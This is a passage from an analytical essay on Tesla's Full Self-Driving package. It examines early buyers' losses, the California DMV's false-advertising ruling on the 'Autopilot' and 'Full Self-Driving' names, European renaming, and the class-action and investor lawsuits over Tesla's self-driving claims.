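Buyers also couldn't normally transfer the package to another car. InsideEVs reported in early 2022 that if an owner sold the car, the new owner got the package. Musk presented this as an advantage, since it would make the cars gain value. But early buyers who wanted what they had paid for had to keep their ageing cars until the software was ready. Musk's recent offer to owners of HW3 cars would help only those who buy another Tesla.

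Tesla did carry some of the risk, because it had promised free computer upgrades to people who bought the package. When Musk admitted in January 2025 that HW3 would need replacing too, he added that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package". Delay makes this promise cheaper to keep, since Tesla will never have to upgrade a car that has been scrapped, but it also means that the car's owner never gets what he paid for.

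A buyer who wants his money back can make a legal claim, but the sum is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in 2025 that, for this reason, no buyer would have much interest in suing alone. Buyers bound by the arbitration clause still have to claim individually.

If a claim under California's consumer laws succeeds, the usual remedy is restitution, which the court defined as the price paid minus the value of what the buyer received. A buyer who paid $3,000 for the package would get back $3,000 if it was worth nothing to them, or $2,000 if it was worth $1,000. LoSavio's side argues for the full $3,000, because Tesla has not delivered anything it could plausibly market as safe, reliable self-driving. It also argues that buyers should get everything back if they would have paid nothing without the misleading statements.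 Courts apply that rule in FTC cases, but most federal district courts have not applied it under California's statutes, and this court left the question open.

Restitution therefore depends mainly on what supervised software is worth to someone who paid for the unsupervised kind. One measure is the subscription price of $99 a month. By that measure, a buyer who had city driving for ten months before he sold his car received about $1,000 in value and should get back $2,000 of his $3,000. A buyer who sold before November 2022 and never joined the test programme received almost nothing and should get nearly all of his money back. But someone who has had city driving since November 2022 had received more than $3,000 in value by the end of 2025 and would get nothing.

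That last result is hard to accept, because a subscriber pays $99 for a month in which he wants the supervised software, whereas the early buyer never chose it. Zachary Shahan of CleanTechnica, who bought in 2019, says the package has been "approximately useless" to him for six and a half years. Valuing the software at nothing is also wrong for an owner who uses it every day. A court could reasonably choose a value in between, perhaps by asking what buyers would have paid in 2017 for supervised city driving that was due in late 2022.

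The calculation is less favourable to people who bought the 2019 bundle. They received working features on the first day, and Armstrong notes that Tesla brought back Enhanced Autopilot, with much the same features, for $6,000 in June 2022. By Tesla's prices, a buyer who had paid $5,000 for the bundle had already received features worth more than that, even if city driving was worth nothing. LoSavio had paid separately for Enhanced Autopilot, so Tesla can't count those features against the $3,000 he paid for Full Self-Driving.

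### Other ways to sell something unfinished

In 2016 Tesla was already using a safer arrangement for customers who wanted a Model 3. They paid $1,000 to hold a place in the queue and could get the money back if they changed their minds. Tesla could have sold full self-driving the same way, taking a refundable deposit of a few hundred dollars to fix the price at $3,000 and collecting the rest when the feature worked. Buyers would have kept their discount, and Tesla, which knew much more about how long the work would take, would have carried the cost of delay. It would have had less cash but a much stronger reason to be realistic about dates, because impatient customers could have taken their deposits back.

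Crowdfunding is closer to what Tesla did. On sites such as Kickstarter, people pay in advance for a product that may never appear, and they often lose their money if the project fails. They accept this because the sites tell them they are backing a project, not shopping, and ask the project's creators to describe what could go wrong. If Tesla had offered the package on those terms, with a warning that the car might need another computer, a buyer who lost $3,000 would have little to complain about.

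Tesla could still return the money, since it had $44 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. Paying $3,000 to each of the 400,000 North American customers it counted at the end of 2022 would cost $1.2 billion, and only some of them bought the original package. A refund that large would have been dangerous at the end of 2018, when Tesla had $3.7 billion in cash.

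## What regulators did

In 2022 the California DMV asked an administrative judge to consider making Tesla repay customers who had lost money. The DMV won its case three years later, but the judge refused that request. The case has changed what Tesla calls its software in California but has returned no money to LoSavio or anyone else who paid early.

### The inquiry and the accusations

California's DMV licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state and to test self-driving ones. In May 2021 it confirmed it was reviewing Tesla's advertising. *California opens probe into whether Tesla's 'full self-driving' option is the real deal* (Krisher and Dazio, 2021) reported that the review concerned a state regulation against advertising a car as autonomous if it does not meet the legal definition. A company that breaks the regulation can lose its testing permits and even its license to make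 cars.

That regulation covers claims about what a car can do when the company advertises it. A company that says "this car can't drive itself yet, but it will next year" does not obviously break it, even if it has poor reasons for the prediction. So from the start, the DMV's complaint differed from that of early buyers.

On 28 July 2022 the California DMV filed two formal accusations, one against Tesla's license to sell cars and one against its license to make them. In the first, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022), the DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to two passages on Tesla's website. One passage described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The other described a car that works out the route, drops its owner off at the entrance and parks itself.

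The DMV cited five dates on which Tesla had advertised this way. The earliest was 28 May 2021, and the others were in June and July 2022. The page had carried the words for years, and 28 May was only eleven days after the DMV confirmed its review, so that is probably when investigators first saved a copy.

The DMV also tried to answer Tesla's most obvious defense, that it had warned people. It quoted Tesla's disclaimer that "the currently enabled features" needed supervision, and argued that this contradicted the names and descriptions and so could not correct them. In general, a disclaimer can narrow a claim but not contradict it. A shop that advertises half-price shoes can exclude boots from the offer, but it can't add that the shoes are full price. Tesla could reply, however, that its disclaimer was about the present and its description of the journey was about the future, so the two did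 not conflict. The DMV therefore needed the judge to read Tesla's claims as being about the cars it was selling that day.

Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, called the DMV's accusations "extremely concerning", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022). While the case was in progress, California passed a law that specifically forbids carmakers to deceive customers into thinking that a car is more autonomous than it is. The DMV based its case on rules that were already in force when it filed, which prohibit misleading car advertisements and deceptive sales practices in general.

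In theory Tesla could have lost both licenses, but a DMV spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the agency would ask for clearer advertising and better warnings to drivers. The newspaper correctly guessed that the outcome would be much milder than revocation.

The DMV spent the next year on research before it asked for a hearing date. It has since said that it filed the accusations in November 2023, but according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, it filed an amended version that month. In June 2024 an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the DMV was right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Judge Juliet Cox of California's Office of Administrative Hearings heard the evidence over five days in July 2025.

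In this kind of proceeding, the judge writes a proposed decision, which the agency that brought the case may adopt or change. Cox finished hers on 20 November 2025. The public did not see it until the DMV announced its own decision on 16 December, according to Mui and Nieves (2025), *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*.

### The judge's reasoning

Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that Cox treated the two names differently and did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false. Tesla has long argued that the word comes from aviation, where an autopilot does much of the flying but the pilot stays in charge. Cox held that the ambiguity was no defense, because a reasonable person could conclude that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant attention. She placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition" of sellers who use ambiguity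 on purpose so they can mislead customers and later deny meaning to.

This comes close to an official finding that Tesla misled people deliberately, but it doesn't prove what anyone at Tesla was thinking. Cox had to decide only whether the advertising was misleading, and she took the phrase about deliberate ambiguity from another source.

The judge was harsher about "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". In a passage quoted in The Daily Dot's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot" as misleading*, she wrote that a consumer who thought the car could travel safely without a driver's undivided attention would be wrong about both the technology and the law.

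Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name to mean that the car drives itself. Electrek found this comical, but a version of the argument is sensible. Anyone who reads the page, signs the contract and then has to keep a hand on the wheel will soon learn that the car does not drive itself, and Tesla's 2016 poll of German owners suggests that nearly all of them knew this. However, an advertisement influences customers before they have learned any of this. Tesla also charged thousands of dollars for a product with that name, so it can hardly have wanted buyers to ignore the name.

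Tesla's other main argument was that the sentence about trips with no action from the driver described what it intended for the future. Cox rejected this because the sentence is in the present tense, saying that the system "is designed to be able to" make the trips. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, at least as Electrek reports it. An architect can truthfully say that a half-built bridge is designed to carry trains, and the longer passage that the DMV complained about is in the future tense, beginning "All you will need to do is get in". Her conclusion about the name does not depend on this point.

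It does matter to early buyers, though, because their complaint is about the future. Cox's reading helped the DMV win but would do little for LoSavio.

### What the case left out

The DMV objected to four things, but not to the hardware statement, which was on the same web page throughout the period it examined. That statement was the easiest claim on the page to prove false, because by 2021 Tesla had already replaced the 2016 computers. The DMV may have left it out because its regulation covers whether a car is autonomous, not whether it has the parts to become so. Cox therefore did not rule on whether the cars had the equipment Tesla said they had.

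The decision also covers only advertising from May 2021 onwards, more than two years after Tesla sold the last of the original packages. Cox's reasoning about the name would apply equally to 2016, when Tesla used the same name for cars that could do much less. But she did not rule on the years before May 2021, so Tesla did not have to defend what it said then.

Cox refused restitution because the DMV had not shown a measurable loss and because working out what each customer was owed would be impractical. Cox did not find that customers had lost nothing. The DMV's case focused on product names and road safety, and it would have needed different evidence to show what owners had paid for and not received.

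### The penalty and what Tesla changed

Cox proposed suspending both licenses for thirty days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she saw no reason to expect the company to stop without it. The California DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It permanently shelved the suspension of Tesla's license to make cars and gave Tesla sixty days to deal with the word "autopilot" or have its sales suspended. (Several news outlets reported ninety days.) Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, said he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance", according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

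Cox had called the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" unambiguously false, but the DMV set no deadline for changing it because Tesla had already replaced "Capability" with "(Supervised)". The threat of suspension therefore depended entirely on "Autopilot", a name she had found merely ambiguous.

A suspension would have hurt Tesla, though less than some headlines implied. Transport Topics reported that Tesla registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month. Some buyers would have gone to another carmaker, but others would have waited a few weeks or bought in another state.

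In January 2026 Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses.

The sixty days ended on 14 February, also the last day Americans could buy the FSD package outright. Electrek (2026) argues that this was not a coincidence and that Tesla rebuilt its whole driver-assistance business around the order. That is possible, but the DMV's order concerned only a word, so it could not have required Tesla to switch to subscriptions. Tesla had other reasons to prefer them, including steadier income and Musk's pay.

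Electrek also argues that the switch let Tesla distance itself from its promise that cars sold with the package would one day drive unsupervised. That is true for new customers, but the switch can't release Tesla from whatever it owes people who had already paid.

On 13 February, one day before the deadline, Tesla petitioned a Los Angeles court to overturn the decision. *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) reports that, besides making its arguments about the DMV's long silence and the lack of confused customers, Tesla called the ruling "factually wrong" and "legally flawed" and asked for the right to use both old names again. A company that believes an order is wrong may still obey it to keep its license while it appeals, so Tesla did not really contradict itself by complying and then suing, though Electrek thought it did. Electrek more persuasively guessed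 that Tesla sued because an official finding of false advertising is awkward for a company asking investors to value it for its robotaxis, and because people suing Tesla can point to the finding.

There were no reports of a ruling on the petition by early December 2026, so Cox's findings still stand.

### Federal agencies

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has done the most about Tesla's driver assistance, but it has concentrated on crashes. Krisher and Dazio wrote in 2021 that it had left automated driving alone for fear of holding back useful inventions, and had become more active only that March. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23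 injuries. The investigation focused on cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes.

These investigations could force Tesla to make the software safer, but not to deliver what a customer paid for in 2017.

Transport Topics mentions that federal prosecutors and securities regulators have also spent years scrutinizing the marketing and performance of Tesla's driver assistance. *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* (O'Kane, 2025) names the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and adds California's attorney general. Neither article mentions a charge against Tesla over the marketing. An investigation without a charge is weak evidence of whether the marketing was honest, because prosecutors may drop a case for lack of proof or because they have more urgent ones.

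The SEC's job is to protect investors, so it would ask whether Tesla misled shareholders. After an earlier dispute about one of Musk's tweets, the SEC required him to have statements that might affect Tesla's share price checked in advance. Electrek mentions this requirement in its account of Cox's ruling and doubts that it changed his behavior much.

The FTC was better placed than any of these agencies to challenge the hardware statement in 2016. Under its reasonable-basis rule, it would only have needed to ask what evidence Tesla had on the day it published the claim. Transport Topics does not list the FTC among the agencies that have scrutinized Tesla.

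### Europe

Tesla has made its largest concession on the name in Europe, where it needed permission to switch the software on. It had kept the name Autopilot there despite the German authority's objection in 2016. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a more restricted version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) than the American one. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, RDW said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", which contradicts what the product's name appears to claim.

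Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe* lists seven more countries that followed the Dutch: Croatia, Slovenia, Czechia, Estonia, Lithuania, Denmark and Belgium. For approval across the European Union, Tesla needs votes from at least fifteen of the twenty-seven member states, and safety regulators in several of them had called the name misleading. A vote due in October 2026 was postponed to December. In early October, Tesla renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites and in its online manuals, but kept the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on its American site.

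The change of name undermines any suggestion that Tesla needed the old one to explain what the software does. Gordon made a similar point in California, saying that he was only asking Tesla to brand its cars properly "as they've done in other markets". But the change doesn't show that Tesla now thinks the old name was dishonest. Tesla wanted votes, and a new name was an easy way to answer one of the regulators' objections. Tesla has also defeated complaints about its marketing in some countries, though not in China, according to InsideEVs.

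European regulators had more leverage than the DMV because Tesla needed their approval before it could release the software there. The DMV had to build a case against a company that already had its licenses, and every month of delay suited Tesla. In Europe, each country's delay cost Tesla sales of software that had been on general release in North America since November 2022.

European regulators' power to keep the feature off the road did not stop Tesla from selling it in advance. In February 2026, two months before the Dutch approval, heise reported that Tesla was still selling the FSD package in Europe for a one-time payment.

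The European experience also gives some support to the warning on Tesla's 2016 web page that regulatory approval might vary widely from place to place. Approval of the supervised software did vary. A Dutch owner waited more than three years longer than a Californian for software that already worked in California, at least partly because of regulators. But the 2016 page described a car that needs no supervision, and neither owner has one.

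### Why it took so long

Tesla put Full Self-Driving on sale in October 2016. The DMV opened its inquiry four years and seven months later, and took another four years and seven months to decide. The second delay is easier to understand, because Tesla contested the case at every stage, the DMV amended its accusations, and the five-day hearing came three years after the first filing. A faster agency might have finished by 2023, but that would still have been too late for anyone who bought the original package.

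The first delay needs more explaining. The DMV argued that the name was false about cars then on sale, and this was as true on the first day as in 2021. Nobody could have proved in 2017 that Tesla would fail to deliver, but that was only a good reason not to accuse it of breaking its promise, which the DMV didn't do. A lack of legal power doesn't explain much either, since the DMV won under general rules about misleading advertising.

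The DMV already knew about the issue. The Center for Auto Safety had written to it about Tesla in May 2018, and from late 2019 the DMV was asking Tesla detailed questions about the software. It probably opened its inquiry because it had new evidence. Tesla's letters of late 2020 let the DMV compare the company's private description of the software with its public one, and Electrek says the inquiry found that they differed. If the letters prompted the inquiry, the DMV could have started it years earlier by asking the same questions in 2016.

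Crashes also influenced regulators. The DMV confirmed its review during a run of widely reported accidents, and NHTSA had become more active because of them. Regulators respond faster to injuries than to undelivered features. In 2023, while Tesla's case was still waiting for a hearing, the DMV took away the license of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. A customer still waiting for a feature has no accident to report and may not think anything is wrong for the first year or two, which is how long LoSavio had expected to wait.

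Tesla's importance to California may also have made officials cautious. The company told the DMV that restricting its business would damage the state's economy, and pointed out that it employed more than 33,000 people at its factory and stores there. The DMV did drop its threat of a factory suspension, but that was reasonable anyway because the complaint was about advertising. There is no evidence that jobs affected when the DMV opened its inquiry.

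Early buyers also had no agency that was clearly responsible for their complaint. The DMV was concerned with whether drivers would overestimate the car, NHTSA with whether the car was safe, and the SEC with shareholders. The FTC's rules did cover the complaint, and in November 2016 the agency could have sent Tesla a letter asking for the tests and calculations behind one sentence on its website. Tesla could have answered in a few days if it had good evidence, or qualified the claim before LoSavio placed his order if it did not.

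## What the courts have decided

No court has yet heard evidence and ruled on whether Tesla deceived the people who bought the FSD package between 2016 and 2019. Judges have spent four years deciding which buyers may go to court, whether they sued in time, and whether they may sue together. For a claim worth a few thousand dollars, the answers usually determine whether anyone gets a hearing.

Owners first sued in April 2017, six months after the launch. They said Tesla had advertised the driver assistance in its new cars as "stress-free" when it was "essentially unusable" (Calfas, 2017, *Tesla Owners Filed a Lawsuit Saying the New Autopilot Is ‘Demonstrably Dangerous’*). Their complaint was about features they could already test. Nobody could yet say that full self-driving was late, because Musk's date for the cross-country drive was still eight months away.

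The lawsuit over Full Self-Driving began in September 2022, when five people sued Tesla separately in the federal court for Northern California. The court merged their cases as *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*.

### The arbitration clause

On 30 September 2023 Judge Haywood Gilliam sent four of the five plaintiffs then in the case to arbitration. His ruling, *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), reproduces the arbitration clause in Tesla's order agreement. Under the clause, a single arbitrator decides any dispute between the buyer and Tesla and cannot hear claims on behalf of other buyers. The clause also covers disputes that arose before the buyer signed, including "claims related to statements about our products". So a customer who believed the hardware statement and ordered a car gave up the right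 to take Tesla to court over that statement, unless the customer wrote to Tesla within thirty days.

Some of the arbitration terms are generous. Tesla pays the arbitration association's fees, the hearing takes place in the buyer's own city or county, and the buyer can go to small-claims court instead. For one person with $3,000 at stake, arbitration is probably cheaper than a lawsuit. But an award settles only one buyer's dispute, so the next buyer has to prove again what Tesla knew in 2016, which would cost far more than $3,000. Arbitration is therefore much better suited to simple disputes, such as one over a scratched door, than to disputes about what a company's engineers believed.

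The thirty-day limit is a particular problem in a pre-sale, because buyers had to decide whether to keep their right to sue over a feature they expected to wait a year or two for. Someone who ordered in June 2017 lost the choice in July, before the feature was late. David Waller, who brought the 2026 case, wrote to Tesla within a week of ordering to keep that right, but few people read a car contract that closely.

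The four plaintiffs argued that Tesla had not given them fair notice of the clause. They had ordered online by clicking a "Place Order" button just below a sentence accepting the order agreement, whose name was a blue link. Judge Gilliam thought this was clear enough because the sentence was as large as the button's text, the screen had little else in colour, and the agreement was only a few pages long, with the clause in its own box. He distinguished a 2019 Kansas case, *Nager v. Tesla*, in which the buyers had ordered by telephone and Tesla could not show that they had agreed to anything.

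| When the buyer paid | Wrote to Tesla within 30 days | Where the buyer can bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before 19 May 2017 | Not necessary | Court |
| From 19 May 2017 | Yes | Court |
| From 19 May 2017 | No | Arbitration or small-claims court |

Tesla sold the original package for two years, and only buyers in the first seven months were exempt from the arbitration clause without having to opt out. The court blacked out the figures for how many later buyers opted out, and a post on a legal blog, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), asked why it had done so. According to Claims Journal, thousands of Californians could have sued together. Tesla had sold the package to roughly 400,000 people in North America by the end of 2022.

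### Suing too early or too late

That left LoSavio. Judge Gilliam relied on Tesla's records, which listed LoSavio as having opted out of the arbitration clause. By the dates the court later adopted, he had bought before the clause applied to anyone. Either way he could stay in court, but the judge also dismissed his claims because he had sued too late.

The time limits for LoSavio's claims ran from two to four years, but he had bought his car in January 2017 and sued in September 2022. He argued that the limits had not begun to run because Tesla had kept making misleading statements the whole time. Judge Gilliam doubted this. In the few advertising cases where courts had considered the argument, they had looked for repeated purchases, as with a woman who bought coconut oil about once a month for five years, relying on the label each time. LoSavio had bought one car. The judge also thought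 LoSavio's injury was plain from the beginning, since he could presumably see the system's limits "each time he drove his car".

This is a poor description of what LoSavio had bought. Driving the car in 2017 showed him only that it could not drive itself yet, which Tesla had told him, and not that the software would not come or that the computer was too weak to run it. If he had sued that January, Tesla could have correctly replied that nothing was due. Tesla's own suggestion, that he should have realized by December 2017, is more sensible, but even then a buyer could reasonably have thought the project was merely late.

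In the same ruling, Judge Gilliam denied the plaintiffs' request for an immediate order requiring Tesla to drop the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", switch off its test software, and tell every customer that terms such as "self-driving" were inaccurate. He denied it because no plaintiff had a claim left in his court, so he did not consider whether Tesla owed its customers such a notice.

He gave LoSavio twenty-one days to rewrite the complaint but doubted that it would help. The case then passed to Judge Rita Lin, who let the main claims in the rewritten complaint go ahead on 15 May 2024. She also let LoSavio argue that he had sued late because he could not reasonably have discovered the problem sooner, and because Tesla's own statements had kept him from suing. The court has not decided whether either explanation is true.

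Judge Lin dismissed the warranty claims. She allowed claims of fraud, negligence and violations of California's consumer laws, as long as they rested on the hardware statement or the cross-country statement. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it would amount to a legal wrong. She did not rule on the merits (Claims Journal, 2024). *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Makes Headway in Court*, on a consumer site about car defects, quotes her view that LoSavio had alleged his reliance on Tesla's claims "plausibly and with sufficient detail".

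Judge Lin's decision to let the fraud claims continue is not evidence that Tesla lied. It does weaken one of Tesla's legal arguments, that the whole dispute is about a long-term goal the company has not reached yet. If that argument fully answered the fraud claims, Judge Lin would have had no reason to let them continue.

### Whether the buyers could sue together

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of many, and the result binds them all. The judge must first certify the class, which requires finding, among other things, that the questions its members share matter more than those that differ from person to person. On 18 August 2025 Judge Lin certified two classes of Californians seeking money: people who had paid for the FSD package before the arbitration clause came in, and people who had paid later but opted out of the clause. A further class, drawn from both, sought a court order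 about Tesla's future advertising. Its members would like to buy the software again but could not trust what Tesla said about it.

All three classes depended on the hardware statement. Judge Lin left the cross-country statement out of the class claims because she saw no evidence that most buyers had seen it. Musk had made it four times, and there was no evidence that it had appeared on Tesla's website. His 2017 post drew about 300 responses and his 2019 post about 2,000, very few for an account that now has more than 200 million followers. LoSavio says he read about the drive before he paid, so he can still rely on the statement in his own claim.

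Tesla objected that its cars had several generations of hardware, so a claim that was false of one might be true of another. Vince Socci, the buyers' engineering expert, said that the sensors in every version coped badly with harsh weather. On his theory, the cars all lacked the combination of sensors, such as lidar, that high-level automation requires. Tesla offered no expert to contradict him. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California therefore held that a jury could decide for all the buyers at once whether the hardware was adequate, but she did not decide that question herself.

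Socci's theory about missing sensors gave the classes a common question, but it is not the buyers' strongest argument. Tesla now runs taxis in Texas with nobody at the wheel and no lidar, which makes the theory much harder to prove than it was in August 2025, though the point about bad weather may survive. The strongest evidence that the hardware statement was false concerns the computers, but that evidence differs from one generation to the next. Tesla replaced HW2 for people who had bought the package, and Musk has conceded that HW3 falls short but has conceded nothing about HW4.

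This point is simplest for the earliest buyers. Everyone in the class that paid before 19 May 2017 bought while Tesla was fitting only one version of the new hardware, HW2. Tesla did not begin changing the computer until that August, so a jury would have to consider only HW2.

### Eleven million visitors

The classes failed on a different question, whether all the buyers had seen the hardware statement. California courts will sometimes infer that a whole class saw a claim, most easily when it is on the product's label. They may also do so when an advertising campaign was so large that hardly anyone could have missed it.

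Tesla had a page on its website, but no label or advertising campaign. Judge Lin reasoned that for a company with no dealers or television advertisements, the page served the same purpose as a label. She acknowledged that some shoppers do not read labels either, but said courts count those shoppers anyway because people are so likely to read labels.

Tesla answered that in December 2019 about 14,000 of its site's more than 11 million visitors, or roughly one in 800, opened the Autopilot page.

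Most of those visitors were not shopping for the package, so these numbers are less damaging than they look. Tesla's table does not give the more useful figure, the share of the package's buyers who opened the page. If 10,000 people bought the package that month, the 14,000 could include all of them or only a few hundred. Judge Lin noted that the count missed people who used ad blockers or private browsing. It also left out the Model S and Model X pages, where Tesla had displayed the statement at times.

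The table has another gap, which matters most for the first buyers. It starts in January 2017 but has no figures for the Autopilot page until that December. LoSavio's class paid between October 2016 and May 2017, so the table doesn't show how many people opened the page while that class was buying. December 2019 is a bad substitute, since by then Tesla had a longer description of the package on the order page, and customers had less reason to look elsewhere.

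The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed to hear Tesla's appeal before trial, and Judge Lin paused the case on 5 January 2026, according to Mealey's *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026). Tesla argued that LoSavio had too little evidence that buyers had seen the statement. LoSavio's lawyers replied that the evidence supported "an inference of class exposure", Law360's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims* (2026) reports. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, supported Tesla and warned of the cost of "overbroad and meritless class proceedings".

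On 16 October 2026 Judges Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress reversed all three certifications. According to *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026), they did so because a customer could buy the package without visiting the Autopilot page. LoSavio therefore could not show that every class member had seen the statement, and the court would have had to ask each of them.

The two courts agreed about how the website worked but disagreed about how much a judge may infer from it. Judge Lin concluded that almost all buyers read the page, because people who spend this much money probably would. The appeals judges would not treat the page like a product label, because a shopper has the label in his hand even if he ignores it, whereas a Tesla customer could go straight to the order form. On this view, Tesla hardly needed its visitor figures, because the fact that buyers could skip the page was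 enough to make each buyer's experience a separate question.

In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected a class of Honda buyers suing over claims about a braking system, even though Honda had made the claims in brochures and in television commercials that ran for months. Judge Lin thought Tesla's case was different because Honda's campaign was fairly short and buyers could learn about the brakes elsewhere, while Tesla kept its statement up for almost eight years on its main source of information for buyers.

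Judge Lin's guess about what people did seems the better one for the early buyers. In 2016 and 2017 the $3,000 bought nothing except what Tesla described, so it would be odd to pay without reading the description. But buyers didn't all rely on the same statements or sources. Zachary Shahan of CleanTechnica gives Musk's forecasts as his reason, not the hardware statement. Waller names Tesla's order page and fourteen news articles, thirteen of them from Electrek. The hardware claim had reached Waller through the press, which fits both Judge Lin's belief that other sources repeated Tesla's message and the appeals court's view that somebody would have to ask each buyer what he had read.

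The buyers have some reason to feel that the courts have treated links on the same website in opposite ways. Judge Gilliam held customers to an arbitration clause that was one click from the order button, whether or not they had opened it. The appeals judges would not presume that customers had opened a page that was also a click or two away. Both rulings helped Tesla, but there is a legal reason for the difference. A person can accept a contract without reading it if he has fair notice of it, while an advertisement can mislead only someone it reaches.

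The appeals court did not publish the ruling as a precedent, so it does not bind judges in other cases. The buyers' lawyers said the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here". They have asked the full court to rehear the appeal and clarify what buyers must show before they can sue together over deceptive advertising, according to Law360. Full rehearings, which in the Ninth Circuit involve eleven judges, are rare, and judges have less reason to revisit a decision that affects only one lawsuit. There were no reports of an answer by early December 2026.

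### The investors' suit

Tesla's shareholders have lost more clearly. They sued in February 2023, saying that Tesla and Musk had misled them about self-driving for four years. They had a good argument that self-driving mattered to the share price, since Musk had said in June 2022 that solving it was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot and being "worth basically zero", according to Fortune.

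Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the investors' case on 30 September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements were legally protected forecasts, remarks too general to sue over (known as puffery), or claims that were not false when Musk or Tesla made them. A 1995 statute protects predictions made to investors if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot show that the speaker knew the prediction was false.

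The Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2025) ended the appeal on 2 December 2025. The three judges, again including Judge Bress, found no sign that Musk disbelieved his own dates. They also read his other claims narrowly. When he called the software "capable of zero intervention drives", they took him to mean that some trips went well, since he had added that he still had to take over. When he called it safer than a human, they took him to be describing a human using the software, since Tesla told drivers to stay fully attentive.

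Less than two weeks earlier, Judge Juliet Cox had finished her decision in the California DMV's case, finding Tesla's product names misleading. The two results are compatible because Cox had to decide what an ordinary customer would probably think on seeing a product's name, while the appeals judges had to decide whether investors had identified particular false statements and given strong reasons to think Musk knew they were false. The appeals judges also read each statement alongside the warnings Tesla had issued with it.

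Much of what defeated the investors' claims would not defeat claims by early buyers. California consumer law has no special protection for forecasts. The hardware statement also does not fit well into any of the judge's three groups, because it described cars Tesla had already built. One of the appeals judges' arguments even works in the buyers' favor. The judges gave little weight to Tesla's cautious letters to the California DMV because the letters concerned only one feature, driving on city streets. But a buyer who had already paid for the rest of the package was waiting mostly for that feature.

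The investors' failure suggests that buyers would struggle to prove fraud. LoSavio's fraud claim, unlike his negligence claim, needs better evidence of what Musk or his staff knew than the investors had.

### The claims still open

Ehsan points out that Judge Lin could certify a smaller class of people who can show that they saw the hardware statement. Tesla's records might identify some of them. It sent the statement to owners and prospective buyers in its November 2016 newsletter, so it should know which recipients then bought the package. The group would be small, and some recipients may have opened the email without reading it, but the lawyers would not have to interview thousands of customers about which web pages they remember.

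Plaintiffs could also build the case on the name, since every buyer indisputably saw the words "Full Self-Driving Capability" when paying. But the name alone is a weaker basis for complaint, because Tesla could say that it described what the car would one day do and that the conditions explained the rest. The hardware statement is easier to prove false, but some buyers may have missed it.

Waller's case, which Migliaccio & Rathod filed in June 2026, is more ambitious. He wants to represent buyers nationwide, a class his lawyers put at hundreds of thousands of people. A class that broad looks optimistic after the October ruling. Most of those buyers never opted out of arbitration, and they are unlikely to have read the same material as Waller. He also sued six years after buying his car, so he will have to explain the delay, as LoSavio did. His proposed class includes owners of cars with Hardware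 1, built before October 2016, which the hardware statement did not cover. A class limited to Hardware 2 and Hardware 3 would be easier to defend.

LoSavio can continue his case alone. The question that broke up the classes does not affect his claim, because he says he saw the hardware statement before he ordered. But he is suing over $8,000 at most, which is too little for a law firm to take the case to trial for the money. Tesla could also easily afford to settle.
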